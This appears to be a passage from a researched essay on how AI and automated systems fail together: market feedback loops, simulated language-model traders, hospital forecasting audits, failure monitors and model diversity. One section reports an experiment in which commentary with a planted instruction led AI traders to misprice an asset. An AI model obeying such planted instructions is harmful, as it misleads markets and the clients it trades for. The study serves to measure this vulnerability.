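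The loop in this example soon dies out, but such loops don't always. In Kohli's simpler version, each round of selling causes a fall that is a fixed fraction, κ, of the one before, so the total fall is 1 / (1 − κ) times the original. A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, 0.8 makes it five times as large and 0.95 twenty times. At 1 or more, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. Each additional fund with the same rule raises κ, and the effect is larger when κ is already high. A fund that raises κ from 0.1 to 0.15 makes the total fall about 6% larger, while an identical fund that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total fall.

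Banks with limits on value at risk face similar pressure to sell. In March 2020, losses exceeded their models' estimates so often that their capital requirements would have risen automatically if regulators had not blocked the increase. Higher requirements would have given the banks another reason to sell.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In the 1980s, US investment firms sold portfolio insurance, a product meant to limit investors' losses. It imitated a *put option*, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. Its formula called for selling shares or stock index futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose, according to a member of the task force that investigated the 1987 crash, writing in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*.

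A simple formula of this kind can require a lot of selling when prices fall. Suppose an investor has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. The formula sets the shareholding at three times the $20 million cushion, or $60 million, and leaves the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the investor loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The formula now allows only $42 million of shares, so the investor, who holds $54 million, must sell $12 million. If formulas like this governed portfolios worth $75 billion, the same fall would require investors to sell $9 billion of shares.

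On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. The task force found that investors were using portfolio insurance to hedge $60–90 billion of shares at the time. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* reports that portfolio insurance sped up the crash because the first losses led to further rounds of selling.

How much of the 1987 crash the selling rule caused is still disputed. A Boston Fed article, *Stock market crashes what have we learned from October 1987*, concludes that nobody can disentangle the causes, but that the markets for the new financial instruments worked correctly. It blames the stock market's trading mechanisms, which could not cope with the flood of orders. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) also describes severe damage to how markets functioned. This explanation is compatible with blaming the selling rule, because such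 a rule does far more harm in a market that cannot absorb the sales.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Unlike the portfolio insurers, who had bought similar products, the hedge funds that ran into trouble in August 2007 had developed their strategies separately and kept them secret. They used computer models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against, in roughly equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the market would barely affect them. In the second week of August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

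The funds do not publish their trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. In 2006 its daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52%.

| August 2007 | Mon 6 | Tue 7 | Wed 8 | Thu 9 | Fri 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
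| Test strategy | +0.50% | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| S&P 500 share index | +2.42% | +0.62% | +1.44% | −2.95% | +0.04% |

The strategy began to lose heavily while the market as a whole was rising. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on loans or mortgages. Its sales moved share prices, causing losses at other funds that held the same shares. Those funds' loss limits then made them sell too. The funds that lost most used methods similar to the first seller's and had the most holdings in common with it. On Friday the selling stopped and prices rebounded.

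An investor who left the test strategy alone all week lost 0.43%. One who halved every position on Thursday evening would have received only half of Friday's gain and lost about 3.4%. The strategy still worked, and most of the second investor's loss would have come from trying to limit the damage. Many funds also traded with borrowed money, which multiplied their losses and forced them to sell sooner. They had borrowed more over the years because competition had reduced their profits. Before trading costs, the test strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.

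An earlier crisis would not have revealed the danger. Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in the same strategy in August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse. Far less money was invested in such strategies then, so a forced sale would have hit fewer similar portfolios.

In a later paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to look for the missing buyers. They simulated a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. The simulated firm lost money that week but made money before and after, which suggests that real market makers cut back from 8 August. The records also point to two earlier bursts of selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. Khandani and Lo call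 their conclusions in both papers tentative because they rest on simulated strategies rather than the funds' actual trades.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The plunge briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

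The lack of buying mattered as much as the selling in this episode, which Ross and colleagues cite as a case of algorithms with similar rules of thumb acting in step. Many automated traders stop when prices move unusually fast, since the cause may be a faulty price feed. That is prudent for one firm, but when many firms stop at once, the remaining sellers find almost no buyers, and each sale lowers the price much more. An automatic five-second halt in trading of the main index future gave buyers time to return, and its price then steadied.

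### Markets with language models as traders

The rules behind those episodes were simple formulas. Language models can weigh the news and each client's situation, so they could behave less uniformly than those formulas did. But they also learned from much the same text, which could make them behave more uniformly.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, a model that buys because of the $20 gap helps to correct the price. The researchers estimated how much of each model's trading was a response to this gap and removed it, then compared the rest, such as reactions to the trend, across all 21 pairs of models.

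The more capable two models were on general tests, the more closely these leftover reactions matched. Capability and having the same provider together explained 48% of the variation between pairs on one measure of capability and 58% on another. Having the same provider had no significant separate effect. But the researchers' list of models has only two from each company, so at most three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Weaker models may also have matched less because their answers were more erratic. The leftover reactions aren't necessarily mistakes, since caution in a volatile market may be sensible.

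For a single model, the leftover part had a variance of 0.021. Averaging several models reduces that, but only to a floor:

variance of the average = 0.010 + 0.011 / N

The value is 0.0155 with two models, about 0.0114 with eight, and above 0.010 with any number. So however many such models trade, they are equivalent to at most about two independent models.

Whether this similarity does harm depends on the models' assumptions. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language models traded alongside *noise traders*, who bought and sold at random. As language models replaced more of the noise traders, the price followed the fair value more closely. This held for all three models, each tested in a separate market. The model that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and fair value kept the price closest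 to fair value.

The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high. With the figure at 120, a trader who believed this would put the true value at roughly 92 to 96, and would sell the asset at 100 when it was worth 120. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three had done so every time with neutral commentary.

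The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the test resembles deliberate deception more than an honest mistake. An early news report that was merely wrong might have a milder effect. The experiment also didn't test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better, because each simulated market contained only one kind.

### Shared models or shared rules

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a future market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The clients' opinions about shares come from a few language models, and by the formula described earlier, these opinions are equivalent to those of only about 2.0 independent investors. Yet having fewer providers did not make market-wide selling worse.

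The simulated agents can invest in 20 large US companies, whose returns Kohli resampled from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of each share, adjusts the portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half of the agents follow a volatility target like the one in the ten-fund example, and 30% follow a rule that halves a client's shareholdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured *extreme selling* as the five-day fall in the whole market, caused by the agents alone, that occurs 1% of the time. This fall was 0.6% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%.

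The models' views mostly moved money from one share to another. If every agent prefers Apple to Exxon, Apple's price rises and Exxon's falls, but the market as a whole hardly changes. Only the risk rules made agents sell everything at once. The agents also checked risk every day and traded immediately, which caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as an older type of automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days.

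Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal-sized model providers | +0.2% |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% |
| Random variation in each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Capping the agents' share of trading on heavy days | −35% |
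| The last three together | −63% |

The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. A jump in volatility reaches all agents at once, so slower trading cannot stop the signal, but agents with different settings respond differently. When every agent used the loss limit, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. The clients already held different amounts of stock, so they reached the limit at different times.

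The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. It reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70% under fourteen alternative assumptions, including that prices react more strongly to sales.

Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. When the agents managed 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedy reduced this to 2.5 points. The agents did not deepen the slower 2008 decline, because they sold early and began buying again before the lowest point.

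These results depend heavily on how Kohli built the market. The agents are sets of rules, not language models. Kohli took the figure for how similar their views are from Ross and colleagues, so the effective number of 2.0 is not a second measurement of that similarity. Other investors appear only as a formula for how prices respond to sales, whereas real ones might buy at the low prices or sell ahead of the agents. All the agents with a given rule start with the same basic settings, which partly guarantees that varying the settings will help. It would help less if real products already vary.

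The most important assumption is that shared views are about which stocks to hold, and only rarely about whether to hold stocks at all. Kohli tested an exception by giving the agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. When every provider's model received it, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether there were five unequal providers or ten equal ones. When only the largest provider's model received it, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it had 10%. Having more providers therefore protected the market well against an error in one model, but almost not at all against an error in all of them.

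Investors who use the same model could also end up with the same rules. For example, if thousands of them ask the same chatbot to set a loss limit, many may get the same number. Kohli's simulation treats shared models and shared rules separately, so it can't show how often one would lead to the other.

### The case against relying on many copies

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that when many AI agents use one foundation model, the risk of a fault in that model does not shrink as the number of agents grows. This seems to contradict Kohli's conclusion. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names.

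Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent that fails on 1% of days, and each failure costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 19 firms typically fail on the worst 1% of days, at an average cost of $19,000 across all 1,000 firms. If all the agents use one model and fail together, the cost on the worst 1% of days is $1 million per firm, and would be the same with 10,000 firms. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk, and that authorities should limit dependence on any single model before a crisis.

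The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they examine different triggers. Nagaraj and Lee start with a fault in the shared model, and Kohli's one-provider test also shows that concentration makes the outcome worse in that case. Kohli's main result is about a market fall that sets off risk rules while the models work normally. A supervisor worried about both triggers would need to limit dependence on one model and also vary the risk rules.

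Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that only prevention works against harm that nobody can undo. This assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. A bad trade is often partly reversible, as the rebound of August 2007 showed, although a fund that has closed cannot benefit from a rebound. Nagaraj and Lee also use illustrative numbers rather than market data. But they identify a danger that adding more providers would not remove. If agents copy each other more under stress, they can fail together even when each uses a different model.

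### Speed

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study how AI affects financial stability. When a shock arrives, a bank's AI can *stay*, by holding its investments and continuing to lend, or *run*, by selling and withdrawing money. Suppose an asset will be worth $100 if nobody runs, and a bank can sell it now for $95. If others run first, the bank will get only $70. Staying is worth, on average, $100 minus $30 times the chance of a run, so selling is better once that chance exceeds one in six. Each sale also makes a run look more likely to the other banks.

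Faster systems shorten the time a bank can safely wait. If a run takes weeks, its managers can see what others are doing, talk to the central bank and still sell in time. But if other banks can sell within minutes, the bank has to act before the evidence is clear. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. They also expect it to make large shocks worse but calm small ones, because a system that recognises a problem as minor will stay in the market and may even buy.

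That combination could create misplaced trust. Danielsson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from August, that confidence in AI grows with its record in normal times, although its knowledge is weakest for rare and extreme events. A bank whose system had handled fifty small shocks well would have little evidence of how it would handle a large one. Danielsson also describes how systems can coordinate without communicating: one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the movement as information and follow.

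This argument is theoretical, and Kohli's comparison of daily and monthly risk checks supports it only in simulation. But the condition it depends on, a reason to sell or withdraw before others do, was present in the episodes of 1987, 2007 and 2010.

### What regulators have said about herding

*Herding* means that many investors buy or sell the same things at the same time. According to Kohli, supervisors including the Bank of England and the International Organization of Securities Commissions warned in 2025 that AI could threaten financial stability through herding and concentration. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, raised the concern that similar models could make firms' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise. The European Central Bank gave similar warnings,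 described earlier.

Some investors share the worry. Kohli quotes a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 24% named herding as a concern.

The experiments cast doubt on the simplest form of the warning, that similar models must destabilise markets. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, similar models with accurate information made prices better. In Kohli's, the concentration of providers did not help predict extreme selling across 240 differently designed markets. An index based on the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in extreme selling. Supervisors who tracked only the market shares of AI companies could therefore miss a danger or wrongly infer one.

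There is little direct evidence from real markets for or against the idea that AI agents make shocks worse, because the agents do not yet manage enough money to leave a clear record and most financial firms still use AI mainly for internal work. Even when agents manage more money, calm markets may not show much of their effect. In Kohli's simulation, agents with 15% of the market raised ordinary annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, but they caused substantial selling on the worst days.

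### Loops outside finance

Loops like this should be possible wherever automated systems respond to a condition they also change. Suppose 100,000 home batteries are programmed to charge when electricity becomes cheap, and each draws 5 kilowatts. If they all start at once, they add 500 megawatts of demand, about the output of a medium-sized power station, and the cheap period ends. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a similar danger in a power grid where AI agents trade energy, herd and make prices unstable. Their scenario is constructed, so it shows how such a loop could arise but not how likely it is.

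Ross and colleagues suggest that models' reactions could also make a shock worse in US medical billing, where hospitals can use AI to claim more and insurers can use it to refuse more. Each side's system would learn from claims or refusals that the other side's system had helped to create. They did not test this. The simulated freight market described earlier comes closer to a test. In that simulation, the market's institutions determined how long the AI shippers kept making similar choices. Similarly, in Kohli's simulation, the trading rules mattered more than the number of model providers.

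## Ways to keep failures apart, and what they cost

Most defences against joint failure address only one cause of it. If the ten hospitals pay for a second laboratory service, their models keep receiving data when the first service fails, but the models still share the same blind spot.

| Route to joint failure | What can block it | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| A shared part breaks | A second supplier or a local copy | Different models on the same network |
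| Separate models share a blind spot | Different inputs or targets, checks against outcomes, fallbacks that need no training data | A second supplier whose model learned from the same years |
| The models' reactions make conditions worse | Varied rules, slower reactions, limits on how many act at once | More accurate forecasts |

(The evidence for the last row comes mainly from the simulated markets described earlier.)

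### An audit for the ten hospitals

A health ministry could check in four steps how exposed the region is.

**1. Listing the shared parts.** For each model, the ministry records the years its training data covers, the inputs, the method, any base model, the computing and laboratory suppliers, what staff do when the model is down, and where the hospital gets extra nurses. Six hospitals turn out to use the same laboratory service, and all ten use the same nursing agency and the same years of training data.

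**2. Measuring shared errors on the rarest past conditions.** The ministry picks the 40 strangest days of the past ten years, such as the peak of the worst flu season, a heatwave and a strike. Each team retrains its model without those days and then forecasts them. Suppose each model fails on 12 of the 40 days (30%), any two models both fail on eight, and all ten fail on three. If failures were independent, any two would both fail on only three or four.

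**3. The teams estimate the crisis failure rate as a range.** The next crisis may be stranger than any of the 40 days, so 30% is the low end. For the high end, the teams alter old records so that 50% of patients with a fever and a cough need a bed, instead of 5%. If every model fails on the altered records, the range is 30% to 100%.

**4. The ministry can recompute the chance of total failure.** All ten models failed on 3 of 3,650 days, or about one day in 1,200. If the ministry had assumed that the models fail independently on strange days, it would have estimated one in 15 million. Three days is a small sample, so the 95% interval runs from about one in 5,800 to one in 450, and the true uncertainty is larger because strange days come in runs. For a high-end estimate, if a new disease arrives once in 30 years and all ten models fail for the 30 days it takes to repair them, that alone causes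 total failure on one day in 365.

The high figure depends on how long the failure lasts. It would fall to one day in 3,650 if the hospitals noticed the problem and switched to something else within three days.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The ministry can compare the models before anyone knows the right answers. Each hospital sees different patients, so every day the ministry sends all ten models the same 100 recent records with names removed. Suppose it investigates whenever the standard deviation of the ten forecasts exceeds three beds.

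| | Lowest and highest forecast | Standard deviation | Average forecast | Beds needed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 28 and 32 | 1.1 | 30 | 30 | Silent |
| Patients unlike any in the old records | 12 and 50 | 12.6 | 30 | 35 | Rings |
| Familiar symptoms, new disease | 28 and 32 | 1.1 | 30 | 48 | Silent |

The unfamiliar patients set off the alarm because the old records contained no common answer for the models to learn. In the last row, 40 of the 100 patients have a fever and a cough. They need 20 beds, but every model forecasts two for them. The average forecast is 18 beds too low, yet the alarm does not go off.

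A shock can make models agree more. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models of the same design to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. When they made the floor slippery, the models' error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while their disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm triggered by disagreement flagged only 2% of runs, though it was set to flag 5% under normal conditions. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. The only sign of the slippery floor was how the block had responded to earlier pushes, and the models made almost no use of it. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that more varied models would not help unless they used that information.

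Comparing predictions with what then happened worked better. On the slippery floor, the gap between the two doubled. A hospital can make the same comparison within a day or so. Suppose ten patients with a fever and a cough arrive each day, and an alarm rings if three or more need a bed. At the old rate of 5%, it would ring on about 1% of days. At the new rate of 50%, it would ring on about 95%, so probably on the first day. The drawback is that a hospital watching 50 groups of patients this way would have a false alarm roughly every other day.

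Where outcomes take longer to arrive, researchers have looked for shared errors inside the models. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two language models both accept, using the models' internal activity. On average, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On one collection of claims that differed from its training data, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.68. A detector like this may therefore become less reliable in a crisis.

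### Monitors that compare new data with old

A data-shift monitor tests whether recent inputs still resemble the training data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tried one on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor ran recent patients' records through a model trained on earlier records, then tested whether the predictions had the same distribution as before. It could do this without waiting to learn which patients had died.

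The monitor detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A monitor that averages over too long a period can therefore miss a short crisis, while one with a short window covers fewer patients, so its results are more affected by chance.

The researchers also retrained the model whenever the monitor found a shift. During the pandemic this worked better than leaving the model unchanged, and in general it worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The reported 0.44 gain in the ranking score is hard to believe, because it would mean the unchanged model did little better than guessing, but the direction of the result is more credible. The best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data, partly because outcomes take time to record, so retraining would have helped little in the first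 days of a new disease.

Another kind of monitor deliberately provokes disagreement between models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes training a second model to agree with the hospital's model on old patients but disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The second model can't do both if the new patients resemble the old ones, so if it succeeds, the old data are probably a poor guide to the new patients. The paper reports tests on groups of 10, 20 and 50 heart patients, so the method may suit a hospital that has seen only a few unusual cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) warns that some monitors treat every shift as a drop in model performance, and so raise false alarms over harmless ones.

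Like the disagreement alarm, these monitors can't detect a pure concept shift, but a real pandemic might still trigger them. If the number of patients with a fever and a cough rises from 10 a day to 40, the inputs have changed, and staff who investigate may discover that the illness has changed too.

### Fallbacks and how they fail together

A fallback that doesn't depend on training data, such as a fixed rule, can keep working when every model is wrong. A hospital could open as many beds as patients needed yesterday, plus 10%. If it normally needs 20 beds and an outbreak raises that by 10% a day, it needs 39 after a week, and the rule opens that many. In ordinary times the rule leaves about two beds empty each day and doesn't account for busy Mondays, so the hospital would normally prefer its model.

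Another option is a safe default, an action a system takes when it is unsure. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests had caused delays. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo then told the whole fleet to pull over and park.

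Asking a person is a sensible default for one car, but the whole fleet relied on the same group of people. Suppose the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If a blackout raises that to 3,000, then 1,800 requests are waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait 90 minutes. One company ran this fleet, so the example doesn't show independently built systems failing together, but separate companies could have the same problem if their cars all stopped in the same streets.

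Hospitals could fail together in a similar way if each turns ambulances away when its forecast is in doubt. A regional alarm would then close ten emergency departments to ambulances at once. Automated traders similarly stopped trading together in the 2010 Flash Crash. The hospitals could close in an agreed order, with no more than two closed at a time, but someone has to settle that order before the crisis.

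Staff can also take over by hand if they have kept the skills to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on lost skills. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who check for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, hospitals that adopted AI at about the same time would all have less practised staff when they switched it off. Regular days without the model would keep staff in practice, but forecasts would be worse on those days.

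### Are people still an independent check?

A person who consults the same model as everyone else may repeat its mistakes. Spiro looked for this on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the language models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to the truth. Allowing for that, the crowd moved only 0.23 percentage points towards the models when the gap between them was ten points, which could easily be chance.

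This is weak evidence that people remained independent. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from 2025 models with the first human forecast made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus users were much more accurate than those models and had little reason to copy them. Aitchison and colleagues report that the best AI systems now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, the people with the best records, so people are probably more tempted to copy them.

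Spiro also found that even before ChatGPT existed, people had biases similar to those of the models. The two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that the models learned these biases from what people wrote. If so, someone who has never used a chatbot could still make the same mistake as one.

A hospital can protect its staff's independence by asking for their judgement before showing them the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on more than 41,000 recorded decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and spotting fake videos. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This method was right 4.45 percentage points more often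 than people who received the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The method did worse when the AI was wrong. If the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Many cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead people too. Overall, the method gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures the advantage would disappear if that fell to about 53%, and at 40% the method would be about three points worse than ordinary advice. (This assumes that people would behave in a crisis as they did in the experiments.)

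Other evidence suggests that people follow wrong advice far more often. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on corporate risk, cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which 79.8% of people did so. The difference may depend on whether people had already reached their own answer.

Advice can improve each person's forecast and still make the group's average forecast worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident. Suppose ten bed managers and a chatbot make independent forecasting errors, each with a variance of 100. If each manager takes the midpoint between the chatbot's forecast and their own, the error variance of each manager's forecast falls from 100 to 50, but the error variance of their average forecast rises from 10 to 27.5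 because every forecast now includes half of the chatbot's error.

### A shared algorithm can do harm without a shock

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that organisations can lose by sharing an algorithm even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than their own methods. For example, suppose two hospitals each want to hire one of three surgeons, whose value to a hospital is 10, 2 and 1. The hospitals choose in random order, and each takes the available surgeon it ranks highest. A ranking is either right or puts the best surgeon last. Each hospital can use a ranking from its own panel, which is right 80% of the time, or from a shared algorithm, which is right 90% of the time.

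If both use the algorithm, neither hires the best surgeon 10% of the time, because they have the same ranking. If both use their own panels, this happens only when both panels are wrong, which is 4% of the time. The table shows the average value of the surgeon that a hospital hires:

| | The other uses its panel | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital uses its panel | 5.82 | 5.51 |
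| This hospital uses the algorithm | 6.31 | 5.55 |

Each hospital is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 5.55, although they would get 5.82 if both used their panels. If the algorithm were right more than 96% of the time, sharing it would be better for both.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. The loss is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another, three firms get 0.551 each instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved that, under a natural assumption about the rankings, self-interested choices cannot reduce the total value by more than half. These results apply to choosing among candidates in normal conditions, so they don't limit the damage from a shock that makes the shared ranking wrong.

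### Arguments in defence of monoculture

Raghavan later wrote a partial defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* disputes several common objections, mostly using examples from hiring. It does not analyse shocks, and it leaves medicine to future work, so each argument needs checking before anyone applies it to a crisis.

The number of forecasts that fail in a crisis isn't fixed, since ten hospitals can all be right or all be wrong. Hedden and Raghavan's reply to one objection to monoculture therefore doesn't carry over from hiring. The objection is that monoculture shuts the same people out of every job, and they reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms the employers use. Their discussion of whether candidates can game a single algorithm also doesn't apply to honest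 mistakes.

Using separate algorithms helps less if they make similar mistakes, so paying for ten models that share a blind spot may waste money.

Hedden and Raghavan also propose pooling, in which everyone uses one system that combines all the separate algorithms. In their hiring simulations, pooling did best, separate algorithms were close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm was further back. In a crisis, pooling can't remove an error that all the algorithms share, and any failure that remains affects everyone. In the earlier example of ten forecasts with large independent errors, the average of the ten failed 11% of the time, while all ten failed together less than 1% of the time. If every hospital used the average, far fewer forecasts would fail, but all of them failing at once would be more than ten times as likely.

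The argument against monoculture that they find most persuasive is about learning. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to discover which of two options was better, because a single group could give up on the better one after a few unlucky results. Similarly, after a shock such as a new disease, ten hospitals that try different forecasting methods and compare results are less likely to settle on a bad one. But monoculture can also help recovery, because one correction can fix all ten hospitals' forecasts at once.

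### When weaker but more varied models win

Suppose the ministry averages ten forecasts. If ten good models are each typically off by 10 beds and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically off by 9.1 beds. Ten weaker models, each typically off by 13 beds but with a correlation of 0.2, have an average that is typically off by only 6.9. The weaker models give the better average unless each is typically off by more than 17 beds.

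Experiments with language models support this. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a formula to combine the probability estimates of 15 models. The weight a model received correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with its individual accuracy (−0.08). But according to *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a group can't beat its best model if that model is clearly better than the rest and they share its biases.

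Averages matter less to the ten hospitals if each relies on its own model. In this example crises fill 1% of days, and the models fail independently within each state:

| | Ten better, similar models | Ten weaker, varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails on a calm day | 1% | 3% |
| Each fails on a crisis day | 90% | 50% |
| Failures a year on days when five or fewer fail | 36 | 118 |
| Days a year when six or more fail | 3.6 | 1.4 |
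| Chance that all ten fail on a given day | 1 in 290 | 1 in 100,000 |

The varied models cause 81 more scattered failures a year but prevent 2.3 days a year on which most of the region fails. They are worth having if such a day does more than about 36 times the harm of a scattered failure, which is quite likely where neighbours lend each other beds. With the bed-lending figures used earlier, a single failure leaves no patient without a bed, while six at once leave 108 patients without one.

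Using varied models helps only if they fail less often in a crisis. If their differences matter only on calm days and they still fail on 90% of crisis days, the region pays for variety and gets no benefit. The 40 strange days in the audit are a better guide to crisis failures than ordinary test results.

Variety also has a cost in accuracy that hospitals can measure. In the Toronto study, training on all seven hospitals' records raised the ranking score by about 0.04 on average, both for university hospitals and for community ones. Hospitals that kept their data apart to make their models differ would give that up. (Some of the gain could survive a compromise, since the community hospitals did slightly better with a model trained first on community hospitals alone.)

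### Who would pay

A hospital that switched alone from a better model to a varied one would see its failures rise from about 7 a year to 13. The other nine hospitals would still fail together, so the number of days with six or more failures across the region would fall only from 3.64 a year to 3.63. The benefit appears when many hospitals switch, and most of it goes to their neighbours' patients. A manager whose board judges them on last year's accuracy would therefore be unwise to switch first.

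Hatmi reaches a similar conclusion for companies, using a simulation with assumed numbers rather than data. Spreading AI systems across suppliers reduced the worst losses by about 15%. Making employees record their own judgement before consulting the AI reduced them by 36% but cut output by 12%. Without regulation, no firm in the simulation had a reason to do either. A start-up has the least reason, because it would probably close before paying for most of the damage.

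Someone responsible for the whole region would therefore have to pay or make the rules. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that driverless taxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal. Similarly, before approving a model, a health regulator could ask hospitals for their results on the 40 strange days.

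The ministry might be able to avoid paying for ten varied models by letting every hospital keep the most accurate one and adding a single regional model with different inputs, such as blood oxygen and the share of virus tests that come back positive. When the regional forecast contradicted the hospitals' forecasts, staff would need to investigate rather than simply switch to it, because if all ten hospitals switched, they would all fail whenever the regional model did. Even if the regional model failed on half of crisis days, it could still expose the shared error on many of the others. The ministry would pay for one extra model, and staff would have to investigate some false alarms.
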